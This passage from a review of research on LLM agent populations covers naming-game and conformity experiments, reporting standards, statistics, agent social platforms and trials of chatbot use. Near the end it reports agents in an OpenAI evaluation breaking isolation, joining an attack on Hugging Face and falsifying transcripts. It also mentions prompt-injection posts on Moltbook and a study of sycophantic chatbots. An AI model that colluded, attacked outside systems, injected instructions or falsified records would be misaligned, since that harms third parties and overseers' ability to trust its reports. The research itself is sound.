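*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, describes a way to study much larger groups without querying the model at every turn. An agent choosing between two words, with a memory of up to five interactions, can have only 1,365 different memories. The team recorded the probability that the model would choose each word given each memory, then used this table to simulate groups. Groups of real models gave closely matching results.

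One study tested QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of words that tend to reveal bias, such as "man" and "woman". Some groups of 24 agents exaggerated the preference that single agents started with. Others developed a preference where single agents had none, or settled on the word that single agents had disfavoured. Single agents chose between "her" and "his" in much the same way whichever model they used, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

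Outcomes become more predictable as groups grow. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60 percent of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72 percent of groups of 10, 98 percent of groups of 100, and practically all groups of 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in the agents' responses almost always determines the outcome.

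The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word a group favours. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with three agents would have wrongly predicted the result for larger groups.

In these simulations, each agent sees only its partner's choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent the current opinions of the whole group and asked it to pick one of two meaningless options. Let m be the first option's lead, as a fraction of the group. For most models, the chance that an agent picks the first option is close to

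P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent picks the leading option 60 percent of the time, so the lead does not grow. If β is 3, it does so 77 percent of the time, and the lead grows quickly.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, and beyond some critical size the group had almost no chance of agreeing. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. Larger groups had more difficulty agreeing in this set-up, whereas in the naming game they mostly still agreed, and more predictably. A finding about group size is therefore hard to apply elsewhere without knowing what each agent could see.

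### What a protocol has to fix

A protocol for such experiments needs to fix at least the model version, prompt, memory, group size, network, order of interaction, stopping rule and number of runs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) also studied the naming game in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, but let agents meet only their neighbours in a network. Their settings differ from those of the other two studies in nearly every row of the table below, where N is the number of agents.

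| | Ashery and colleagues | Flint and colleagues | Mehdizadeh and Hilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four, including GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Prompt | Predict what "Player 1" will choose | Predict what "Player 1" will choose | Choose for yourself |
| Memory | Usually 5 interactions | 5 interactions | 2, 5 or 10 interactions |
| Group size | Usually 24 | 2 to about 10,000 | 16 |
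| Network | Anyone can meet anyone | Anyone can meet anyone | Eight networks, three neighbours per agent |
| Order | Random pairs | Random pairs | Random pairs of neighbours |
| Stopping rule | With committed agents: 95% matches in the last 3N interactions | 98% matches in the last 3N interactions, or 1,000 rounds | 1,600 interactions |
| Runs | 20 to 40 per model | 1,000 per model and word pair at N = 24 | 18 per network and memory length |

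A protocol has to state memory length and network structure together, because each changes the effect of the other. On the four decentralized networks, which had short paths between all agents, lengthening the memory from two interactions to ten raised the average time for a group to settle from 419 interactions to 615. On the other four, where agents formed tighter clusters or depended on a few central members, the same change cut the average time from 926 interactions to 190.

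In the clustered networks, different neighbourhoods often settled on different letters, even though about nine in ten pairs matched by the end. A study that reported only how many pairs matched would have missed this division. The stopping rule also matters, because many of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups had not yet settled at 400 interactions.

They left the temperature and similar settings at the provider's defaults, which can change, so nobody can be sure of repeating the study exactly. To see whether the results depended on the model, they showed 240 saved situations to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice as Gemini about 95 percent of the time. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because small differences between agents can send whole groups in opposite directions, as happened with the "her" and "his" groups. Only full runs with the other models would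 reveal whether their groups diverge in this way.

### Conformity and what it measures

Many experiments on conformity among agents adapt the work of Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people answer an easy question about the length of lines after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the group on about 32 percent of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recreates the situation by listing identical wrong answers from "Participant 1" to "Participant 7" before the model replies. It uses this setup as a baseline to measure what changes when the participants have identities or when one of them disagrees with the others.

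*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Asch's design for human subjects transfers poorly to language models. His question was so easy that a wrong answer matching the group's could safely be attributed to social pressure, which, according to the paper, has no meaningful counterpart in a language model. On a hard question, a model might follow seven others simply because their agreement is evidence. A protocol for conformity should therefore include the model's answers to the same questions when it is alone and the exact way the prompt presents the other answers. It should also record whether the model may reason before replying, a factor that *LLMs Trust Their Own* tests separately.

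Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-ups to the work of De Marzo and colleagues. The follow-ups suggest that models' tendency to follow the majority in laboratory experiments with meaningless choices can also lead them to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

Of the items here, the order of interaction has the least evidence behind it. It plainly matters in a conformity test, because the last agent to answer sees the most answers, but nobody has yet shown that it changes the result of the naming game.

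### An open suite for groups of hundreds

Large groups are expensive to run if a model is queried for every move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model to write a strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into code. The code plays without further queries, and developers can inspect it before anyone uses it. Their open evaluation suite runs groups of 4 to 256 agents through three games, in which players contribute to a public good, pay to prevent a disaster, or share a resource that regrows.

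Willis and colleagues generated 9,216 strategies with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They instructed the models to favour the group in half of the strategies and to be selfish in the other half. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows how well everyone did in the end, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

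| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 |

Selfish instructions took over in all three games when the groups had 64 members, but group size also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it among all players. A player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, which is enough by itself to make selfishness more advantageous in the larger group. To isolate the effect of group size, researchers could raise the multiplier with the number of players so that each player's return stays the same. The experiments are also limited because the agents cannot talk to one another and have only two possible moves.

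### ODD+LLM

Researchers who simulate societies with simple, rule-based agents have had a standard template, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), since 2006. It is meant to let someone else rebuild the simulation, and its core is a set of equations or rules for how the agents behave. Nobody can write such an equation for a language model. What a language-model agent does depends on the prompt that the software assembles at each step and on how the software turns the reply into a move. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends the template with five blocks that cover this. The last column shows what the blocks would contain for the authors' own version of the naming game.

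| Block | What it records | Naming game |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | Memory, tools, possible actions, what agents see of one another | Last five interactions; each agent sees only its partner's choice |
| B. Identity | Personal profiles, their exact wording, whether they change | No profiles |
| C. Inference configuration | Version and settings of each model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, temperature 0.7, July–August 2026 |
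| D. Behavioural submodel | How the software builds each prompt and reads each reply | Outside observer predicts "Player 1"; up to three retries for an unreadable reply, then a random letter |
| E. Validation | Number of runs, variation between them, controls, human comparisons | 20 runs per version |

Block C has a separate record for every model in the study, including any judge. Block D has a full record of the main query type and a list of the others. A configuration file in the right format can serve as Block D, so authors would not have to describe the same settings twice.

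To test whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game of Ashery and colleagues with 24 agents and the letters Q and M. They ran a baseline and seven versions that each changed one detail. In the baseline, the group settled on M in 7 of 20 runs, or 0.35. Six of the versions changed details such as the memory layout or how agents paired up, and the share of runs that settled on M ranged from 0.30 to 0.55, which chance could explain.

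The seventh changed the point of view. The original prompt asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" will choose. The changed prompt told the model that it was a player, as a programmer who overlooked that instruction naturally would. The groups then agreed on M in all 20 runs, and did so in about 5 rounds instead of 16. Tests of single agents did not predict this. With empty memories, they chose M 68 percent of the time as observers and only 59 percent as players.

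Ashery and colleagues stated the instruction in their paper, so the experiment shows what can happen when a reader misses a detail, not when a paper omits it. Downes and colleagues also used a different model and temperature, and the original groups might have reacted less. Sensitivity varies greatly between models. Ye and colleagues, cited by Downes and colleagues, found that changing only the layout of agents' personal profiles moved cooperation by 76 percentage points in one case but by about 1 point with DeepSeek V3.

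Downes and colleagues then reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether an independent programmer could determine each item or would have to guess. For the items on building prompts and reading replies, 77 percent of the scores (236 of 306) were below "fully determined", including scores for partial descriptions. No paper fully specified its main query, and 93 percent did not report how often the software could not read a reply. The average paper left 25 choices open, which allows more than 33 million versions of one study even with only two options per choice, though the rebuilt naming game suggests that many of them would give similar results.

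One person did all the scoring with a new checklist, so the 77 percent figure is rough. No one has shown that the template helps, either. A fair test would give some programmers the ordinary paper and others the completed blocks, then compare how closely each group reproduces the original results.

### Translating a human experiment

Many agent studies copy an experiment on people, which raises the question of what should stand in for each part of it. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, treat this as a problem of translation. They match the two kinds of study at four levels:

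- The person, with a lifetime of background knowledge, becomes a language model.
- The participant, with an identity and a memory, becomes an agent with a persona and a memory store.
- The group discussion becomes a set of rules for exchanging messages.
- The experimental procedure becomes an automated workflow.

Researchers first identify what the original study measured and how. They then choose a counterpart for each part and justify it, either as a literal copy or as a way to spell out something people take for granted. For example, the payoff rules might carry over unchanged, while a free discussion needs rules about who speaks when. Finally, they vary their choices to see whether the result depends on them. This guards against what Deck and colleagues call translation hacking, which means adjusting the design until it gives the desired answer.

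They tried the method on an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which groups of five students chose a rule for distributing income before learning what their own income would be. Of 34 human groups, 23 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, as did 29 of 33 groups of agents. With so few groups, this is only borderline evidence that groups of agents choose this rule more often than groups of people.

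Translating the personas made a clearer difference. With English personas, 30 of 34 groups chose the same rule as most of the students. With Spanish personas, only 17 did, and 15 groups reached no agreement. When Deck and colleagues used Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups preferred to maximize the lowest income, a rule that only one human group had chosen. Depending on which version they used, a researcher could have concluded that agents are more united than people or less united. Deck and colleagues do not treat the human result as the correct one, because what people choose does not determine what is fair.

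### Tiers of evidence

Researchers who want agents to stand in for people need a stricter comparison. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a systematic review, found that studies often rely on face validity, meaning that the behaviour looks plausible. This is weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Language models may also reproduce a famous result from memory, because their training data includes descriptions of the classic experiments.

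Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, proposes to grade findings in three tiers.

| Tier | What the finding must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | Appear in at least one model under standard conditions |
| 2. Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of altered set-ups, in at least three model families, and not reverse when the payoffs stop favouring the familiar result |
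| 3. Transferable | Also match the human figure within a set margin, with transcripts that fit the human mechanism |

The third tier requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference from people may only mean that the study was too small. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between agents and people must lie within the equivalence margin. For contributions to a public good, the margin is 10 percent of what each player starts with. A model that contributes 5 percentage points more than people on average would pass if the interval ran from 2 to 8, but not if it ran from −3 to 13.

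Bin Tareaf applied this to 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models in five settings, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and the naming game. Only the formation of conventions reached Tier 2, and nothing reached Tier 3. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. People's contributions fall over time, while those of seven models rose. Allowing players to punish free riders raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison.

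Some changes that should make no difference had large effects. Swapping the order of the two possible actions in the prisoner's dilemma cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Significant effects followed 8 of the 71 changes that only presented the same information differently, compared with 56 of the 111 that changed what the agents knew or how they were told to think. Most models were therefore fairly stable when only the presentation changed, but a researcher cannot tell in advance which models will be unstable.

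In Bin Tareaf's experiment on conventions, all agents initially saw the list of names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. In several models, each of the first 20 pairs matched on that name, and he at first wrongly concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one. When he shuffled the list for each agent, agents running on the same models still agreed, but only after 75 to 129 interactions. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their list from the start.

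Even the Tier 2 result only just qualifies, because it held in seven models from the minimum of three families, and two of those families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer. For seven models, Bin Tareaf could estimate how large a committed minority had to be to overturn the convention, and none matched the human threshold of 21 to 25 percent.

The models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so leading models might do better. Bin Tareaf published his human benchmarks and margins before the first run, but he added the tiers later, and another researcher could reasonably set the boundaries between them differently. The human figures come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so even a Tier 3 finding would transfer only to a narrow group of people.

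### Counting runs instead of agents

A study with 20 runs of 24 agents has 480 agents but far fewer independent observations, because agents in the same run influence one another. The correction is the same as for repeated questions to an agent with a memory, with the agents in a run taking the place of the questions. It divides the number of agents by the design effect. If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.5 = 12.5, and the 480 agents carry as much information as about 38 independent ones. If the agents within each run agree completely, the correlation is 1 and the study has 20 independent observations, one for each run.

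Larger groups therefore add very little precision. Doubling each group to 48 agents raises the effective number from 38 to 39, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 77.

Counting agents instead of runs can also make noise look like a finding. In the rebuilt naming game, 7 of 20 baseline runs settled on M, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 to 57 percent. Treating the 480 agents as independent would shrink the interval to between 31 and 39 percent. The version that reached 55 percent would then look clearly different, although 20 runs are too few to distinguish it from the baseline. A researcher would need more than 90 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 35 and 55 percent.

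Mehdizadeh and Hilbert followed this rule by basing their main tests on 432 runs rather than the 691,200 interactions they logged. Broader claims need a larger unit than the run. Their conclusion about centralized networks rests on four such networks, and more runs on those four could not show how a fifth would behave. Bin Tareaf's 9,115 runs provide a lot of evidence about twelve particular models, but they count as at most twelve cases for claims about language models in general, and seven of those models are from the Qwen series.

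## Records of agents interacting on public platforms

Experiments on populations of agents are usually small and short, and many use a single model. Public platforms supply records of much larger groups. Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit whose members are agents. They post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a public copy of the platform with 2.6 million posts by 175,886 agents over 78 days. Many different people set up these agents, on a variety of models, and no researcher told them what to discuss.

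Researchers who use these records give up experimental control, because nobody assigned agents to forums at random or decided what each one would read. When two agents write alike, one may have influenced the other, or their owners may have given them similar instructions. The archive has no column for an agent's model, instructions or memory, so when a group's behaviour changes, researchers can't rule out a model update as the cause.

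### The first Moltbook study

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* analyses 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the platform's first twelve days. It defines AI socialization as "the adaptation of an agent's observable behavior induced by sustained interaction" in a society of AI agents, excluding the agent's own drift and the effects of outside events. This definition also leaves out training, but it includes any change in behaviour caused by such interaction, whether or not the agent has learned a norm.

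The study first asks whether posts across the platform became more alike. A small language model turns each post p into an embedding vₚ, a list of 384 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The centroid of day t is the average embedding of that day's Nₜ posts:

cₜ = (1 / Nₜ) Σ vₚ.

One measure compares the centroids of days i and j by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

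centroid similarity = (cᵢ · cⱼ) / (|cᵢ| |cⱼ|).

The other compares every post p from day i with every post q from day j and averages the results:

pairwise similarity = (1 / (Nᵢ Nⱼ)) Σ Σ cos(vₚ, v_q).

Suppose each embedding has three numbers and each day has two posts. Monday's posts are (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), and Tuesday's are (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both centroids are (0.5, 0, 0), so the centroid similarity is 1. But each of Monday's posts has a similarity of only 0.25 to each of Tuesday's, so the pairwise similarity is 0.25. The centroid can therefore stay the same from one day to the next while the posts remain diverse.

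If every embedding has length 1, pairwise similarity equals centroid similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two centroids, which here is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Varied posts partly cancel out when averaged, which makes their centroid short, but centroid similarity doesn't reflect that length.

On Moltbook, centroid similarity rose to nearly 1 within days, while pairwise similarity stayed low. New phrases kept appearing and old ones disappearing. After the first three days, posts stopped getting closer to their ten nearest neighbours. Some of the early rise in centroid similarity may reflect the growing number of posts; the study's network for the first day contains only 19 agents. If the average similarity between posts stayed at 0.1, centroid similarity would be about 0.69 between two days with 20 posts each and nearly 1 between two days with 20,000 each, because chance affects an average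 more when it is taken over fewer posts.

To measure individual adaptation, the study compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed little, and they moved in unrelated directions, no closer on average to the centre of the platform. Votes had no visible effect either. From one batch of ten posts to the next, agents moved towards their most upvoted posts and away from their least upvoted ones no more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled. The last test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the one the agent had commented on, with a random post from the same day as the baseline.

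To examine collective structure, the researchers mapped who commented on whom each day and ranked agents by PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. The top-ranked agents' share of influence fell after the first few days, and the agents in the top ranks kept changing. The researchers also posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. By comparison, 81 percent of the posts in the study's data had comments, so many agents may never have noticed the requests.

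The study calls the overall pattern "interaction without influence". A few accounts may strongly affect that result, though, because three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments and the test of interaction treats each comment as a separate event. The test also uses 40 posts per agent, while the average author wrote 7.5 in the whole period. We may therefore learn little from the test about ordinary members.

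### A year on Chirper.ai

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) reached a different conclusion about Chirper.ai, a platform resembling X. The study covered 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents started with a short description of their personality, called a backstory, and then acted without human direction.

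The agents showed homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. They were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts already resembled their own. Agents in the same cluster of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as agents from different clusters.

Connected agents became about six times more similar over a year, which is evidence that they influenced each other. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching backstories cannot fully explain the increase. Meanwhile, agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy predicted an agent's political leaning more accurately when they used information about its neighbours as well as its backstory, which raised the score on a common accuracy measure from 64 to 69 out of 100.

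They present the work as descriptive, not causal. All the agents may have grown more alike, whether or not they were connected, and the platform's posts did become easier for an automatic detector to recognise as machine-written over time. Connections that last a year may also be unusual. A stronger test would compare connected pairs with unconnected pairs that were equally similar at the start.

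### Why the results differ

Twelve days may be too short for agents to change, but 100 days evidently wasn't enough to make long-standing members of Moltbook adapt either. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.1 million posts from that longer period. Of 42 topic forums, 12 became significantly more uniform and 8 significantly less so, while the platform as a whole diversified. But none of those 12 forums showed significant convergence among agents active in at least ten different weeks.

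Li and colleagues attribute the convergence to sorting. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to another forum chosen at random. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4. The first posts are weaker evidence of sorting than they seem, because an agent can read a forum before posting and copy what it finds there. Ruling this out would require a record of what each newcomer read.

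The choice of measure can also change the answer. The first study looked for convergence across the whole platform, which can miss forums that each become more uniform while moving apart from one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied other measures to a month of activity by 148,000 agents and concluded that agents respond strongly to rewards and enforce community norms. Its evidence on rewards is that popular agents wrote most of their posts after their most upvoted one. This could happen without any response to votes if upvotes were easier to get in the platform's busy early days.

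On 9 February, the day after the first study's data end, agents published more than 356,000 token-trading messages. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing such messages in forums devoted to other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. Such reactions help sustain norms in animal groups, but the complaints do not show that any offender changed its behaviour.

The finding that no stable leaders emerged also depends on the measure. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Both findings can be true if attention is concentrated on a few agents each day, but those agents change from day to day.

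The platforms differ more clearly in how humans direct the agents. Moltbook agents normally wake on a schedule, but their owners can also tell them to post at any time. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish scheduled posting from owner-prompted posting by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which suggests human influence. The rest were unclear.

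Irregular posting is only a rough sign of human involvement, because a faulty server can also cause it, and agents that posted irregularly were no more likely to write promotional posts or show other signs of human involvement in their text. Still, an owner who keeps dictating posts could easily hide an agent's response to its peers. Security researchers found that about 17,000 owners controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If agents with the same owner correlated at 0.5, the whole population would provide as much information as about 34,000 independent agents.

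Chirper.ai ran every account itself. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the platform's engine, then ChatGPT, gradually refined each account's characteristics, so agents could move away from their backstories without any influence from neighbours. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the platform later used a pool of models, so a change to the pool could affect many agents at once. Chirper.ai may also have provided more repeated contact than Moltbook. About 43 percent of Chirper.ai's follow links were mutual, compared with 2.9 percent of Moltbook's commenting relationships. Following is easier than commenting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

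Researchers disagree about which platform's agents have memory. The first Moltbook study lists Moltbook agents as having memory and Chirper.ai agents as lacking it. But Hashemi and Macy, who had Chirper.ai's cooperation, write that each Chirper.ai agent remembers its past posts and actions, and Li and colleagues believe that Moltbook agents have no explicit memory of their own history. If Hashemi and Macy and Li and colleagues are all right, memory could help explain why only the Chirper.ai agents seemed to change. Researchers can't settle this from Moltbook's records, which don't show which agents had a memory store.

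Of these explanations, a short time span has the most evidence against it, at least for periods up to 100 days. Repeated contact and human direction are more plausible, but nobody has varied either while keeping the platform the same. Researchers also need to guard against chance patterns. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, fixed the sampling schedule, measures and controls before observing Moltbook. Each observation sampled up to 250 posts from each of three age bands, the oldest being 12 to 24 hours. Posts from neighbouring observations used more similar words than posts from observations paired at random, but several other apparent patterns failed their controls.

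### Reconstructing what agents saw and did

A record of what each agent could see makes influence much easier to study. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could reconstruct the page and the list of recent edits available before each agent wrote. They found that agents chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to how common each option was in view. For wording, the probability of using form A rather than its rival B is

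P = a + (1 − a − b)s,

where s is A's share of the uses on the page, a is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the chance of writing B when only A is visible. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09 on average. If they are equal and A has 80 percent of the uses, an agent writes A about 77 percent of the time. When the page and recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time.

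These agents influenced one another through the text in front of them, without any memory. The first Moltbook study would not have detected this because it tested for influence in an agent's later posts. De Marzo and colleagues caution that the record shows which text was visible but not which text an agent read. The record survived only because four researchers and the wiki's operator preserved it.

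A company's internal logs can show more than public records, including an agent's reasoning. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the group's behaviour from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Two people from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They sorted the messages by purpose, rebuilt the order of events and traced which agents had given work to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that began with a single coordinating agent.

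Even this record was missing a small share of the communication, and METR had to reconstruct the times of messages. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI supplied a more complete set after METR reported that the earlier one was too limited, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report.

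### What a platform should log and release

Outsiders cannot build a complete record by copying a platform's public pages. The Moltbook archive's collector could fetch at most 36,000 posts a day, but agents wrote 371,085 on 9 February. Only 23.8 percent of the archived posts with a nonzero comment count have any comments in the archive. For a complete record, the platform would therefore have to keep at least the following.

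| What to log | What it helps to establish | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version behind each action | Whether a model update caused a change | Everyone |
| Instructions and memory settings, with dates of changes | Whether the agent's set-up changed | Settings for everyone; text for vetted researchers |
| Items shown to the agent before each action | Whether it could have copied another agent | Vetted researchers |
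| Trigger: schedule, owner or another agent | Whether a person directed the action | Everyone |
| A random code for each owner | Which agents are not independent | Vetted researchers |
| Posts, comments, votes and follows, with times | Whether similarity came before or after contact | Posts and comments for everyone; the rest for vetted researchers |
| Deletions, outages and changes to the platform | Whether the record or the rules changed | Everyone |

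Chirper.ai could record each agent's model directly because it ran the agents. Moltbook would have to ask owners for this information, and some would give wrong answers or none. It would have the same problem recording triggers. Recording what an agent was shown is easier, since the platform sends the posts itself and needs to store only their identifiers. If 100,000 agents each loaded 50 posts six times a day, 16-byte identifiers would take up less than half a gigabyte daily. The platform should store these logs where agents cannot alter them, and keep old values when a score or profile changes. The Moltbook archive keeps only the latest version of each record.

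Privacy limits what a platform can publish because the agents are run by people. Gautam and colleagues withheld the list of who follows whom, since clusters of agents could reveal who runs them. Yet their archive has a column for the owner's account name on X. Replacing names with random codes would help, but distinctive text or posting times may still identify someone. An agent's instructions can also include private details about its owner. Vetted researchers could work with this material on a secure server and export only results that a reviewer has checked.

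Logs can also create security risks. Passwords and access keys should never enter a research log, especially as Moltbook's exposed database once allowed people to post as any agent. The archive also contains 9,247 posts that match known patterns of prompt injection, which is text designed to make an agent that reads it follow new instructions. It is better to label these posts than to delete them, because they are evidence of how agents manipulate one another. Any AI system that analyses the archive should have no access to email, passwords or the open internet.

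Researchers also need records of incidents that companies would rather not publicise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations, or at least review them. An access agreement should state which records researchers will get and what the company may remove from their report.

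## Comparable studies of people who interact with AI

Researchers can erase an agent's memory and rerun an experiment, but they can't do this with people, who also differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. This makes it harder to study the third kind of AI socialization, in which AI takes part in people's social lives and upbringing.

*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named their AI-enabled stuffed toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their other animals. When its battery ran out, it told one of them to find a charger, and he searched the house without asking an adult. A toy like this can praise and comfort a child, but it has no needs or feelings for the child to consider. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) similarly argues that teenagers learn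 social norms partly from unexpected reactions, such as a friend taking offence at a joke, and that a chatbot that always agrees provides few of these. Both arguments rest mainly on research into human relationships, so they identify effects to look for but don't show that those effects have occurred.

### Four randomized trials

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

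People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk more because of it. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop, since the study had no group without a chatbot.

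The random assignment does allow a causal comparison of voice with text. Both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group after adjustment for daily use, with regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03. But the type of chatbot affected daily use, which was 6.16 minutes for the expressive voice and 4.35 for text. Adjusting for use therefore removes part of the effect of the voice and can make the groups less comparable.

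Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth. They found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B that makes its replies more personal and friendly, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people were 6 points sadder to end conversations with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. The warmer versions were also 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session.

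Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (95 percent confidence interval: −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so any average effect over four weeks is probably very small. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it doesn't show the effect of a month of chatbot use itself. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

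*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so flattery seems to have changed how satisfying people found that contact, but not how much of it they had. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

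*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT conversations on any device. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This is a small effect. If the groups were otherwise alike, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 percent of the time. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

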